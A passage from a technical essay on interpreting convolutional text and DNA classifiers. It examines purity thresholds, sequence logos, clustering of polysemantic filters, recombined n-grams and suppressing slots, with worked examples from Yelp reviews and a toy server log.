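They then tested whether scores below these thresholds could be ignored. In a model trained on MR, a set of about 10,000 short movie reviews, they replaced each filter's ReLU with a function that sets any pooled score below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. At a purity of 0.75 this removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. They report similar results for Elec. So the model doesn't need many of the pooled values, and an explanation can leave them out without losing much.

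This doesn't mean that the network contains a sharp threshold. A filter's contribution to the class score grows steadily with its pooled score, and Jacovi and colleagues call the threshold "presumably soft". Removing low scores might do no harm because, if a filter gives ordinary phrases about the same score in every text, it adds roughly a constant to its class score. Removing such constants from both positive and negative filters changes few decisions. A useful comparison would be to remove the lowest 44% of each filter's scores, regardless of purity. If accuracy held up just as well, the purity calculation would have added little beyond a cutoff based on score alone.

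One filter in the MR model lost 99.99% of its activations, which leaves roughly one out of about 10,000 reviews. A single review has a purity of either 0 or 1, so even a filter unrelated to the output can pass the purity test by luck when the threshold is near its highest activation. Jacovi and colleagues rightly treat this filter as useless to the model, but an automatic procedure would still report its surviving n-gram as a detected pattern. Requiring a minimum number of texts above the threshold would guard against this.

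The server log shows another weakness. Suppose that, of ten sessions, six have a pooled score of 5, two have 4 and two have 3. The network marks the six sessions that score 5 for review.

| Threshold | Sessions at or above it | Marked for review | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The method sets the threshold at 4, although a score of 4 never leads to a review, because two false alerts alongside six real ones are within the permitted 25%. If there were nine sessions at 5, two at 4 and one at 3, purity would be 75% with no threshold, and everything would count as detected. The result depends on how common the class is. In the balanced review data, about half the predictions agree with any filter by chance, so 75% is a real improvement. In a log where 1% of sessions cause an alert, a filter could raise the chance of an alert to 30% and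 never reach the required purity, while any filter for "ignore" would reach it with every n-gram it scored. It makes more sense to judge purity against the class's overall share of the predictions.

A filter can also have high purity while hardly affecting the decision, because purity only measures agreement. This happens when a filter with a tiny readout weight responds to phrases that usually occur alongside a strong filter's phrases. Assigning each filter to the class with its largest readout weight causes another problem when there are more than two classes. A filter with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and −5 would be assigned to the first class, although its main effect is to lower the third class's score.

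A filter's readout weight can also be a poor guide to its estimated effect on the outcome. Ayers and colleagues regressed the actual outcomes of the complaints on the pooled scores. Two filters had nearly equal readout weights, 0.77 and 0.75, but their estimated effects were 0.01 and 0.32.

Jacovi and colleagues point out that agreement between any one filter and the final class weakens as a network gains filters, because more filters contribute to the decision. Requiring a fixed purity then discards more n-grams. Their models had 10 or 50 filters, compared with 300 in Kim's, so the value of 0.75 should be checked before it is used for a larger network.

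Other methods that use the network's output avoid some of these problems. *Deep EHR* (2018), which predicts chronic disease from medical notes, feeds the network a single n-gram and subtracts the log-odds of disease for an input of pure padding from the log-odds for the n-gram. This directly measures the phrase's effect, but on the whole network rather than on a single filter, and in a real note another phrase might outscore it. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data* (2021) selects, for each filter and sequence, the stretch of DNA that contributes most to the prediction, as an alternative to the stretch with the highest activation. In a one-layer network with a linear readout, an analyst can set the threshold at the score where the filter's contribution reaches a stated size. Removing a filter and rerunning the network (ablation) is a further check.

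Researchers also combine the rules. *Evidence for the role of transcription factors in the co-transcriptional regulation of intron retention* (2023) first keeps only sequences with confident predictions, above 0.65 or below 0.35, and then applies the half-maximum cut. *Deciphering RNA modification and post-transcriptional regulation with NetRNApan* (2025) compares each filter's average highest activation in the positive and negative sequences, and reports 135 informative motifs from 256 filters. This comparison helps researchers choose which filters to read, but doesn't determine which of a filter's n-grams count as detected.

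### Pooling a lower score

Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, dispute the assumption behind all of these methods that high scores matter. They took a network based on Kim's and pooled each filter's second-highest, third-highest or lower-ranked score in a text instead of its highest. Across five datasets, including movie reviews and a set of questions, they found that accuracy "varies arbitrarily" as the rank changes. They conclude that the size of a score has no apparent relation to its importance.

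The conclusion goes too far. Madasu and Rao don't say whether they trained a new network for each rank. If they did, each network could learn filters whose second- or third-highest score was informative, for instance by responding to several words that tend to occur together. The experiment would then show that a classifier can be built around other ranks, which counts against the idea that the maximum is uniquely suited to text. But it wouldn't apply to a network trained with max-pooling, where the readout receives only each filter's highest score. If they did not retrain, the result would count more strongly against the maximum being uniquely suited to text, but a filter's top few scores in one text often come from similar phrases, so replacing one with the next may change little.

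The experiment also ranks scores *within* a text, whereas purity relies on a threshold that compares one filter's pooled score *between* texts. A filter's highest score in a text can still be low for that filter, in which case the score is uninformative and the n-gram that produced it is accidental.

Madasu and Rao also looked at which words pooling selected in misclassified movie reviews, using filters of width 1. In "it is also stupider", pooling selected "is" for nearly half of the filters or more, while in another sentence it selected "disintegration" for almost none. They take this as a failure of pooling. But counting filters treats negligible and high scores alike, so many of the selections of "is" may be accidental.

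### Sequence logos

For DNA, the usual way to summarise the selected windows is a *sequence logo*. Stack the windows on top of each other and compute $p_i(n)$, the fraction of them that have letter $n$ in slot $i$. Then work out how much each slot narrows down the choice of letter, in bits:

$$I_i = \log_2 4 + \sum_n p_i(n)\,\log_2 p_i(n)$$

A slot that always holds the same letter has 2 bits of information, and one where all four letters are equally common has none. In the logo, the letters of each slot form a column of height $I_i$, and each letter's share of that height equals its frequency. Koo and Eddy use this formula for $I_i$, which assumes a background where the four letters are equally common. Kelley, Snoek and Rinn instead use the letter frequencies of the human genome as the background.

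A logo is built only from windows in real sequences, so it avoids the impossible combinations that the top entries in a slot-score table can suggest. But it treats the slots separately, so it doesn't show which letters occurred together and can make two exact patterns look like one vague pattern. The server log also has four kinds of event, so the same formula applies. If half of the selected windows are "open, write" and half are "login, logout", slot 1 shows open and login at equal height, slot 2 shows write and logout at equal height, and each slot has 1 bit. The logo would look the same if the filter had selected all four possible pairs of these events equally often, even though "open, logout" scores below the threshold and "login, write" never occurs.

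A rarer family can be too small to see in the logo. If it supplies 5% of the windows, its letters take up at most 5% of each column's height. Since each occurrence counts separately, one very common n-gram can also dominate a logo even if many others score higher. The logo shows how often each letter occurs in the selected windows, not how much it adds to the score.

These losses make comparisons with known motifs harder to interpret. Angermueller and colleagues compared the logos of their 128 filters with databases of protein binding patterns and found significant matches for 20. Any of the other 108 may show an undiscovered pattern, a fragment of a known one or a blend of several, and the averaged frequencies alone don't show which.

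### An example from medical records

*Deepr* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2016) applies the same approach to hospital records. Each record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses and procedures, with special codes for transfers and for the time between visits, in five ranges from "up to one month" to "over twelve months". A convolutional network with max-pooling predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned readmission within six months. To read the filters, the researchers collect code sequences that produce large responses and keep those that are frequent in each outcome class. They give no numerical cut-off for "large" or "frequent".

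Requiring n-grams to be frequent removes flukes, which is useful in records full of unusual combinations. But it also removes rare patterns that may be decisive when they occur, and a pattern's frequency in the data doesn't indicate how strongly the filter responds to it.

Slots are harder to interpret here than in text. Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the codes within each visit to create more potential patterns, so a code's slot is often due to chance. In all 18 motifs they print, the three codes are in alphanumeric order, which suggests that they sorted the codes before listing them. The motifs are therefore best read as sets of codes that occur close together, not as sequences of events.

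One of their filters shows why a list of strong n-grams is only a starting point. Its three motifs are dialysis with a return within a month, type 1 diabetes with diabetes education and the adjustment of an implanted device or drug pump, and type 2 diabetes with a similar adjustment after one to three months. These could all belong to one family, the regular care of chronic illness, or the filter could have learned dialysis and diabetes separately. Three examples are too few to tell, but clustering all the n-grams above the threshold by their slot scores might settle it.

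## Finding out whether one filter holds several patterns

Jacovi and colleagues use this kind of clustering to look for mixed filters. If the usual account were right, all the n-grams above a filter's threshold would resemble one another, as "had no issues", "had zero issues" and "had no problems" do. For each filter, Jacovi and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Score every n-gram in a corpus and keep those above the filter's threshold.
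2. Write each of these as a vector of its slot scores, so that "still working perfect" becomes (1.58, 1.22, 3.62).
3. Cluster the vectors with an algorithm called *mean shift*.
4. Read the highest-scoring n-grams in each cluster, together with the cluster's *centroid*, the average of its vectors, which shows how much each slot contributes.

The vectors contain only scores, so two n-grams with no words in common lie close together if the filter treats their words alike.

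### A filter with two clusters

The one filter whose clusters the paper prints comes from a model trained on 560,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, and it counts towards the positive class. Mean shift split its n-grams into two clusters, with 83% in the first and 17% in the second. These are the centroids and the top n-grams, with the slot scores added up:

| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score | Cluster |
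|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Centroid* | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 | 1 |
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 1 |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 1 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 | 1 |
| (hyphen) super compassionate | 0.51 | 3.17 | 5.01 | 8.69 | 1 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 | 1 |
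| *Centroid* | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 | 2 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |

Most phrases in the first cluster combine a filler word, an intensifying adverb and a word of praise. Phrases in the second begin with "go wrong" or similar words.

A positive filter can respond to "go wrong" because Yelp reviewers overwhelmingly use it in phrases such as "can't go wrong" and "won't go wrong". When the filter's three slots cover "go wrong when", the negation is just outside the window, but "go wrong" alone still predicts a positive review in this data. The filter would respond just as strongly to "a lot can go wrong when", so labelling it "praise" would describe the reviews it was useful for rather than the words it detects.

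Jacovi and colleagues summarise the centroids as low-medium-high and high-high-low. These labels compare slots within one centroid, so they depend on the baseline of each column in the slot-score table. Changing a baseline moves all the vectors by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the clusters or the difference between the two centroids in any slot. The second centroid is 2.12 higher than the first in slot 1 and 2.67 lower in slot 3, while in slot 2 they differ by only 0.20.

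### Mean shift and its bandwidth

Mean shift finds the regions where vectors are densest, and the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of regions in advance. The paper's code requires scikit-learn, whose *MeanShift* implementation starts with a ball of fixed radius around one vector. It averages the vectors inside the ball, moves the centre to that average, and repeats until the ball stops moving. It does the same from many other starting points. Balls that start in the same dense region stop in nearly the same place, and the algorithm merges these end points into one cluster centre. By default, it also assigns stray vectors to the nearest centre, so an n-gram that barely passed the threshold and resembles nothing else still joins a cluster.

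The radius is called the *bandwidth*, and the number of clusters depends on it. Running the procedure on just the nine n-grams in the table gives five clusters with a bandwidth of 1, the two published clusters with 2.5, and a single cluster with 4. Jacovi and colleagues don't state the bandwidth they used. Their first cluster is quite spread out, with "overall very worth" and the hyphen phrase 3.66 apart, more than the 3.42 between the two centroids. In the notes provided with their code, they warn that "clustering is not an exact science".

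If the user gives no bandwidth, scikit-learn estimates one from the data with *sklearn.cluster.estimate_bandwidth*, using a default setting of 0.3. In Debian's *mean_shift_.py*, an older copy of the code, this function finds the radius of the smallest ball around each vector that contains 30% of all the vectors, then averages these radii. This can work for a filter with one large family and one small one, if the large family is compact. But if a filter has four families of equal size, each contains only 25% of the vectors, so every ball must reach into another family and the estimated bandwidth will tend to merge them. It therefore makes sense to try several bandwidths, and to trust a split more if it persists over a wide range of them.

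Some mixtures are hard to find at any bandwidth. In the server-log filter, "open, write" has the slot scores (2, 3) and "login, logout" has (3, 2), so they are only 1.41 apart. If the two n-grams had the same score in each slot, no clustering of slot scores could separate them, so someone still has to read the n-grams inside each cluster.

### Why mixing has a price

A filter sums its slot scores, which limits how well it can keep two patterns apart. The argument below follows from the scoring formula alone.

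Take two n-grams, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, from different families of the same filter. Build a *recombined n-gram* $\mathbf{r}$ that takes some of its slots from $\mathbf{a}$ and the rest from $\mathbf{b}$, and a second one, $\mathbf{r}'$, from the events left over. Each slot score of the originals appears exactly once in the recombined pair, so if $s$ is the filter's score,

$$s(\mathbf{r}) + s(\mathbf{r}') = s(\mathbf{a}) + s(\mathbf{b})$$

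A bias doesn't matter here because it adds the same amount to both sides. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ both score at least $t$, the right-hand side is at least $2t$, so $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{r}'$ can't both score below $t$. At least one of them passes every threshold that both originals pass. (If the originals differ in only one slot, recombining them just gives the originals back.)

In the server log, "open, write" and "login, logout" score 5 each. Swapping their second events gives "open, logout", which scores 4, and "login, write", which scores 6, so the total is the same (5 + 5 = 4 + 6). With a threshold of 4.5, "login, write" would set off an alert, and it scores higher than either pair the filter learned. This does no harm because a write never directly follows a login on this server.

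Two n-grams of width 3 can recombine in six ways, which form three complementary pairs. For "was super intriguing" and "go wrong when", which together score 17.70, these are:

| First recombination | Score | Second recombination | Score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go wrong intriguing | 13.93 | was super when | 3.77 | 17.70 |
| go super intriguing | 12.97 | was wrong when | 4.73 | 17.70 |
| was wrong intriguing | 10.97 | go super when | 6.73 | 17.70 |

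The paper doesn't give this filter's threshold, but it can't be higher than 5.16, the total of the second centroid, because a centroid is an average of n-grams that all pass. So at least four of the six recombinations pass, and three of them score higher than "was super intriguing", the highest-scoring natural n-gram in the table.

The highest-scoring recombination takes the better event in each slot:

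$$\sum_k \max(a_k, b_k) = \frac{s(\mathbf{a}) + s(\mathbf{b})}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |a_k - b_k|$$

For the two Yelp centroids this is 5.34 + 2.50, or about 7.83 when the terms are added before rounding. The more two families differ in their slot scores, the further their best recombination scores above both. So the mixtures that are easiest to find by clustering also have the highest-scoring recombinations. These higher scores also account for part of the gap between a filter's best natural n-gram and its best possible one.

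A filter can therefore mix two patterns cleanly only if the data lack the high-scoring recombinations. "Go wrong intriguing" scores 13.93, but nobody writes it, so its score never affected training. If such a recombination occurred only in positive reviews, the network's accuracy might not suffer, but the filter would be detecting a looser pattern than the two phrases an analyst had listed for it.

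The Yelp filter may also respond to some negative phrases. "Was" in slot 1 and "wrong" in slot 2 contribute 5.13, so "was wrong" followed by any word that scores at least 0.03 in slot 3 reaches 5.16 and passes the threshold. A complaint that "our order was wrong" could therefore count slightly in favour of a positive review, depending on the next word. Another filter could offset this by responding to "was wrong" and counting towards the negative class, but this one can't lower the score of "was wrong" without also lowering the scores of other phrases with "was" in slot 1 or "wrong" in slot 2.

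Recombinations can also make a mixture harder to detect by clustering. In the example where the purity rule set the server-log threshold at 4, "open, logout" would also pass the threshold. Its slot scores are (2, 2), a distance of 1 from each of the original pairs, so it fills the gap between them and makes mean shift more likely to return one cluster.

This suggests that mixing is easier with a large vocabulary, where most combinations of words never occur, than with short stretches of DNA. Two eight-letter patterns that differ at every position have 254 recombinations, and a bacterial genome contains essentially all of them. At least 127 must pass the threshold. Such a filter would rarely be useful in a one-layer network unless the recombinations meant the same thing as the originals, though later layers in a deeper network might distinguish them.

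### Why training might produce mixed filters

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*, and they occur in many kinds of network. The most common explanation is a shortage of units. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2022) with proposing that networks represent more features in a layer than it has neurons, which they call *superposition*. For example, a network with 10 filters that has to recognise hundreds of ways to praise a restaurant would benefit from using each filter to detect more than one of them.

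Sharing a filter works best when the patterns rarely occur together. In superposition theory, each input contains only a few of the many possible features, so features that share a neuron seldom interfere. Max-pooling is another reason in text filters, because it keeps only each filter's highest score. If a review contains both of a filter's patterns, the lower-scoring one adds nothing to the decision. The network loses little if few reviews contain both.

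A filter in a one-layer network has one readout weight for each class, so all its patterns push the decision in the same direction. "Super intriguing" and "go wrong" can share a filter because both predict a positive review. If "super intriguing" shared a filter with a common complaint, any weight that helped with one would hurt with the other. Filters that mix patterns in such networks should therefore mostly combine ones that predict the same class, whatever their wording.

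Mixing may also be an accident of training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes work in which random starting weights, regularisation (a penalty on the network's weights or activations during training) and noise happened to align several features with one neuron early on. Further training then reinforced the overlap, even though the network didn't need it to perform well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) adds that neurons may be polysemantic even in an untrained network with random weights. The same should hold for convolutional filters, since random weights give high scores to unrelated words. Any count of mixed filters should therefore include an untrained network for comparison.

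Researchers have tested some of these explanations, but mostly in very small artificial models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews this work. Elhage and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons arise in a one-layer network trained on synthetic data with sparse features. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) found that the best way to divide a network's capacity tends to make the less important features share it. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that regularisation and noise can produce polysemantic neurons by accident. None of these studies involved filters that slide over sequences, and the explanation based on the readout is inferred from the formula and still needs to be tested.

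A shortage of filters probably doesn't fully explain why some filters mix patterns, because trained networks also contain many near-duplicates. In *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model*, Pei, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained two networks on human DNA, each with 300 first-layer filters. In both, the known pattern that the most filters matched was the binding site of CTCF, a protein involved in DNA looping. Spare filters don't necessarily detect new patterns, so a network can have both duplicates and mixed filters.

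Testing the explanations on text would take fairly little compute. One could train networks with 10, 50 and 300 filters on the same reviews, repeat each run from several random starts, and count the mixed filters with a fixed threshold rule and bandwidth. If a shortage of filters is the main cause, the share of mixed filters should fall steeply as the number of filters grows. If many mixed filters remain at 300, accident becomes more plausible. Jacovi and colleagues trained models with 10 and 50 filters but didn't compare how much mixing occurred at each size.

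### How common mixed filters are

Jacovi and colleagues write that a single filter "can, and often does" detect several distinct families of n-grams. They don't say how often, and they give the clusters of only the Yelp filter. Their three datasets all consist of positive or negative reviews, and their models are small, with 50-entry embeddings and at most 50 filters. If a shortage of filters and a shared readout encourage mixing, it should be most common under these conditions. The Yelp example shows that a trained filter can be mixed, but it is weak evidence about a network with 300 filters and six classes. Their published code includes cluster descriptions for every filter of a demonstration model trained on movie reviews, so anyone could count the mixed filters in that model, although the count would depend on the bandwidth.

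*What Does a TextCNN Learn?* (Gong and Ji, 2018) has the closest thing to a published count of mixed filters. Gong and Ji trained a network with two convolutional layers on 5,452 questions, sorted by whether the answer is a person, a place, a number, a description, an abbreviation or some other thing. Each layer had 192 filters, 64 each of widths 3, 4 and 5, and the network classified 92.4% of test questions correctly. They ran every n-gram in the data through every filter and looked at the three that scored highest. If all three came from questions with the same label, they gave the filter that label, and otherwise they called it "other". They labelled 95 filters "other" in the first layer and 51 in the second.

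A single pattern can occur under several labels, so this result doesn't show that half of the first-layer filters were mixed. One "other" filter from a second network, which Gong and Ji trained on movie reviews, had the top n-grams "explores the difficult relationship", "defuses this provocative theme" and "reducing our emotional stake". These share a clear grammatical pattern that has little to do with sentiment. The method can also miss a mixed filter. It would count the Yelp filter as purely positive, since both of its families predict positive reviews. That filter's three highest-scoring n-grams in the table all belong to the first cluster, so a top-three list would leave out "go wrong".

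Some of Gong and Ji's filters look mixed. They call a filter a *bridge* if its activations correlate above 0.4 with those of each of two other filters, and those two correlate below 0.1 with each other. The top four n-grams for one first-layer bridge were "How many equal", "How many hostages", "How many soldiers" and "Who lives at". This bridge correlated at 0.57 with a filter for questions about numbers and at 0.48 with a filter for questions about people, and those two filters had almost no correlation with each other.

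If this filter mixes two families of n-grams, the mixing probably causes few errors. Recombining "How many hostages" with "Who lives at" gives six ungrammatical strings, such as "Who many hostages" and "How lives at", so the high-scoring ones almost never occur. The two families point to different classes, which would be a disadvantage in a one-layer network, but the second layer here can combine this filter with others to distinguish the two kinds of question. The filter might still detect a single family, because three of the four n-grams are about people. The slot scores of all its high-scoring n-grams would help to decide between these readings.

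Gong and Ji counted 42 bridges in the first layer and 1,642 in the second. One filter can bridge many pairs, which is why the second count exceeds that layer's 192 filters. They also found 165 pairs of first-layer filters with correlations above 0.6, another sign that networks duplicate some patterns even when other filters seem to be shared.

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of mixed filters in text, DNA or logs since then. For a count to be useful, researchers would have to report the threshold rule, the bandwidth, and how they decided that two clusters were unrelated. That decision takes judgment even for the Yelp filter, whose two families differ in wording but both indicate praise.

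### Labels that hide a second pattern

Geneticists have labelled thousands of filters, but their usual methods would seldom reveal a mixture. Pei and colleagues turned each of their filters into one table of letter frequencies and searched a database for proteins with a similar binding pattern. If a filter resembled several patterns, they kept only the best match. This is reasonable when the proteins are related, because they often bind to almost the same sequence and the extra matches add little. But a filter that resembled the patterns of two unrelated proteins would also get only one label.

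Later steps then rely on that name. Pei and colleagues measured each filter's influence by fixing its output at its average value and recording how much the predictions changed. They then compared the filter's influence across tissues with the activity of the gene for the matched protein. The correlation was 0.66 for a filter matched to the protein HNF4G. If such a filter also responded to a second protein's pattern, some of its influence would come from that pattern, and researchers would attribute that part to the wrong protein or treat it as noise.

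Only 108 of the 300 filters in one network and 113 in the other resembled a known pattern. Pei and colleagues take the rest as a sign of new patterns that the database lacks. Some may detect new patterns, but others may blend known ones, as with the unmatched logos of Angermueller and colleagues.

*Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets* keeps more of the information. The researchers trained 1,000 networks and kept the known patterns that matched filters in at least 50 of them. They then compared these patterns with one another and listed a pattern as secondary only if it resembled a higher-scoring one. This removes near-duplicates without discarding unrelated matches. But the method still starts from one table per filter, so two patterns in the same filter are averaged before the search begins.

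This kind of averaging is still standard. *WTKO-CNN* (2026) analyses 64 filters of width 10 from each of five training runs. It merges the sequences that activate a filter into one consensus pattern and accepts database matches with a *p*-value below 0.05. If the researchers didn't correct that loose threshold for the number of patterns in the database, a blend could easily match one by chance. The strict lists in Thompson and colleagues' work on protein aggregation reduce blending, but a limit of ten sequences per filter can leave out a weaker family entirely.

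It would be better to cluster the windows before averaging them. With one-hot DNA, each selected window already has a vector of slot scores, so an analyst can run mean shift on these vectors, draw a logo for each cluster, and search the database for each logo. If two clusters from the same filter match unrelated proteins, the filter gets two labels, each listed with its share of the windows.

Recent work on large DNA models mostly takes a different approach. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* studies Borzoi, which predicts the activity of DNA from its sequence using convolutional layers followed by a transformer. The researchers trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, instead of labelling Borzoi's own filters. The autoencoder rewrites the activations of the early convolutional layers as a set of features, only a few of which are active at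 a time. Many of these features correspond to the binding pattern of a single protein, so a layer can contain separate patterns even if its individual filters don't show them clearly. The result doesn't show how many of the filters were mixed, because the method would also help if each pattern were spread over several filters.

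## Working out what cancels what

Clustering sorts the n-grams that pass a filter's threshold, but it leaves out near matches that fail. These can fail because a filter's score is a sum, so a large negative term can offset a large positive one. The class score is also a sum, so terms can offset each other later in the network too. "Cancellation" can therefore mean that one slot offsets another within an n-gram, that two n-grams offset each other within a filter, or that two filters offset each other in the readout.

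Jacovi and colleagues found cancellation between slots in trained text filters. The n-grams of one filter can cancel each other under some kinds of pooling, but not under max-pooling. Cancellation between filters follows from the formulas and occurs in small artificial networks, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is in text classifiers.

### Near matches that one slot holds down

Jacovi and colleagues suspected that some slots serve to rule words out. That would help explain why the best natural n-grams seldom have the top word in every slot, since a slot that only has to keep "not" out can give a weak score to whatever else stands there. To find such slots, they take the highest-scoring n-grams in each cluster and search below the threshold for n-grams that differ from them in only a few slots. They call the results *negative n-grams*. These are some of the results for one filter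 in a model of the Elec product reviews, with one changed word allowed:

| n-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **'m really pleased** | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.5 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.4 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| **is surprisingly good** | 2.3 | 4.32 | 2.8 | 9.42 |
| is probably good | 2.3 | −1.66 | 2.8 | 3.44 |
| is not good | 2.3 | −3.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
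| **am very satisfied** | 2.01 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 9.26 |
| not very satisfied | −2.6 | 2.17 | 5.09 | 4.66 |

"Pleased" contributes 5.05 points with or without a negation in front of it, so the filter can respond to the negation only by giving "not" a low score. Replacing "really" with "not" lowers the total by 5.26 points and drops the phrase below the threshold. A slot whose low score keeps an otherwise matching n-gram below the threshold is a *suppressing slot*. "Not" scores −2.6 in slot 1, −3.4 in slot 2 and −2.49 in slot 3, so it lowers the phrase's total wherever it appears in the window.

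The words with negative scores are better evidence than the low totals, which would prove little alone. Slot 2 has negative scores for "not", "only", "no" and "probably", and slot 3 has them for "upset", "dissatisfied" and "disappointed", as you would expect of a filter that detects praise. A top n-gram scores well in most of its slots, so changing one word usually lowers the total, and a search for the lowest-scoring neighbours would find low totals even in a filter with random weights.

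Suppression subtracts a fixed amount from a phrase's score, so high enough scores from the other words can outweigh it. The paper doesn't give this filter's threshold, but it must be above 4.66, the score of "not very satisfied". A phrase with "not" in slot 2 would therefore pass only if its other two words totaled more than 8.06. The best pair among the listed words, "'m" and "satisfied", totals only 7.68.

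The Yelp filter with two clusters seems to have a suppressing slot as well. Most of its praise phrases have a filler word in slot 1, such as "was" or "a", but n-grams with "not" or "n't" in that slot don't pass the threshold. "Super intriguing" scores 9.00 in slots 2 and 3, and the threshold is at most 5.16, so "not" would need a slot-1 score below −3.84 to keep "not super intriguing" below the threshold.

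Jacovi and colleagues write that filters "often" suppress negated phrases in their introduction, but "sometimes" in their conclusion. They print the negative n-grams of a single filter and give no count, so it is hard to tell which word is right. Some filters are designed in a way that prevents them from suppressing anything. For example, Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, restricted filter weights to values near 0 and 1, where a weight of 0 accepts any value.

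Suppression also helps explain single predictions. In one negative review, the best match for a positive filter was "overall a bad". "Overall" and "a" contributed 3.93 points and "bad" subtracted 1.16, which left the phrase below the threshold. An explanation that gave only the total of 2.77 would not show that "bad" had lowered the score.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, studied the same effect in image networks. They argue that training produces negative weights, even though ReLU discards negative scores, because some images both excite and inhibit a unit, and without those weights the unit would respond to them by mistake. In text, "'M not pleased" both excites and inhibits a filter in the same way.

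Their results are also a reason to search among near matches instead of listing a filter's lowest-scoring inputs. In later layers, the images that most inhibited a unit often had no visible connection with those that most excited it. People could learn to predict one set from the other only for the first layer. The n-grams at the bottom of a text filter's ranking may likewise be chance collections of low-scoring words. Hamblin and colleagues also warn that when unrelated features overlap in a network, which is called superposition, inhibition may only be removing the effect of the overlap. Large positive and negative contributions therefore don't prove that the input contains anything relevant to the unit.

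### Where the Case 2 test puts zero

Jacovi and colleagues divide negative n-grams into two cases. In Case 1, a low-scoring word replaces a high-scoring one. In Case 2, a word with a strongly negative score replaces one with a small positive score. They treat only Case 2, where the new word adds a penalty, as suppression.

To identify it, they remove the lowest negative slot scores, at most as many as there are changed words, and check whether the rest would pass. If one word has changed, an n-gram $\mathbf{u}$ belongs to Case 2 when

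$$s(\mathbf{u}) < t < s(\mathbf{u}) - m$$

where $s(\mathbf{u})$ is its score, $t$ is the threshold and $m$ is its lowest slot score, which must be negative. Without "not", "'m not pleased" would score 7.64, so it belongs to Case 2 if the threshold is below that. Without "upset", "'m really upset" would score only 4.45. That is too low to pass, so by this test the filter doesn't suppress "upset".

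Removing a slot score amounts to setting it to zero, so the test assumes that zero is neutral. But each column's zero point is only a convention. Take 2 points from every entry in slot 1 of the server-log filter and add them to every entry in slot 2. The threshold stays at 4.5, and this is what happens to two pairs that differ from "open, write" by one event:

| Pair | Total in both tables | Original slot scores | Total without negative scores | Shifted slot scores | Total without negative scores |
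|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logout, write | 1 | −2, 3 | 3 | −4, 5 | 5 |
| write, write | 3 | 0, 3 | 3 | −2, 5 | 5 |

Neither pair belongs to Case 2 with the original table, but both do with the shifted table, even though the filter treats every session the same as before. "Logout, write" never occurs on this server, but "write, write" occurs in one of the example sessions, so the problem also affects natural n-grams.

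A better test replaces the changed event's slot score with the slot's average over the data. If event $v$ stands in slot $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the average score in that slot, the question becomes whether

$$s(\mathbf{u}) - T_{v,k} + \mu_k > t$$

Moving points between slots changes $T_{v,k}$ and $\mu_k$ by the same amount, so the left-hand side stays the same. The three example sessions contain seven windows, and the average score in slot 1 is 13/7, or about 1.86. If the first event had this average score, both pairs in the table would score 4.86 and pass. Both therefore count as suppressed, whichever table the analyst starts from. Pei and colleagues also used an average rather than zero as the baseline when they measured the influence of whole filters.

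An average still needs a stated population. Among the example sessions, the only events that come directly before a write are one open and one write, which average 1 point in slot 1. Against that baseline, "write, write" would reach only 4 and would not count as suppressed. The safest statement names the comparison: a write in slot 1 scores 2 points less than an open and 1.86 less than the average first event. (In logs whose slots can be empty, zero is a real baseline, and the original test asks a sensible question.)

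### Two n-grams in the same filter

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference when only one of two features is present from interference when both are, and notes that n-grams never cause the second kind because two different n-grams can't occupy the same window. This holds only at a single position. A whole text can contain both n-grams, and the steps between the filter and the readout then determine how they interact.

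Suppose that a filter scores n-gram A at 5, B at 4, C at −5 and everything else at 0, with a readout weight of 2 for some class. Its contribution to the class score is:

| Steps between filter and class score | Text with A and B | Text with A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling, then ReLU | 10 | 10 |
| Sum, without ReLU | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, then sum | 18 | 10 |
| ReLU, then separate weights by position (2 for A's position, −2 for the other n-gram's) | 2 | 10 |

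With max-pooling, the higher-scoring of two n-grams hides the other. They don't oppose each other, since either would raise the class score if it occurred alone. For example, if a review contained both "was super intriguing" (10.01) and "go wrong bringing" (9.90) from the Yelp filter, deleting the first phrase would lower the pooled score by only 0.11, because the second would take its place. Someone who saw only the small drop might wrongly conclude that the first phrase didn't matter or that something had cancelled it.

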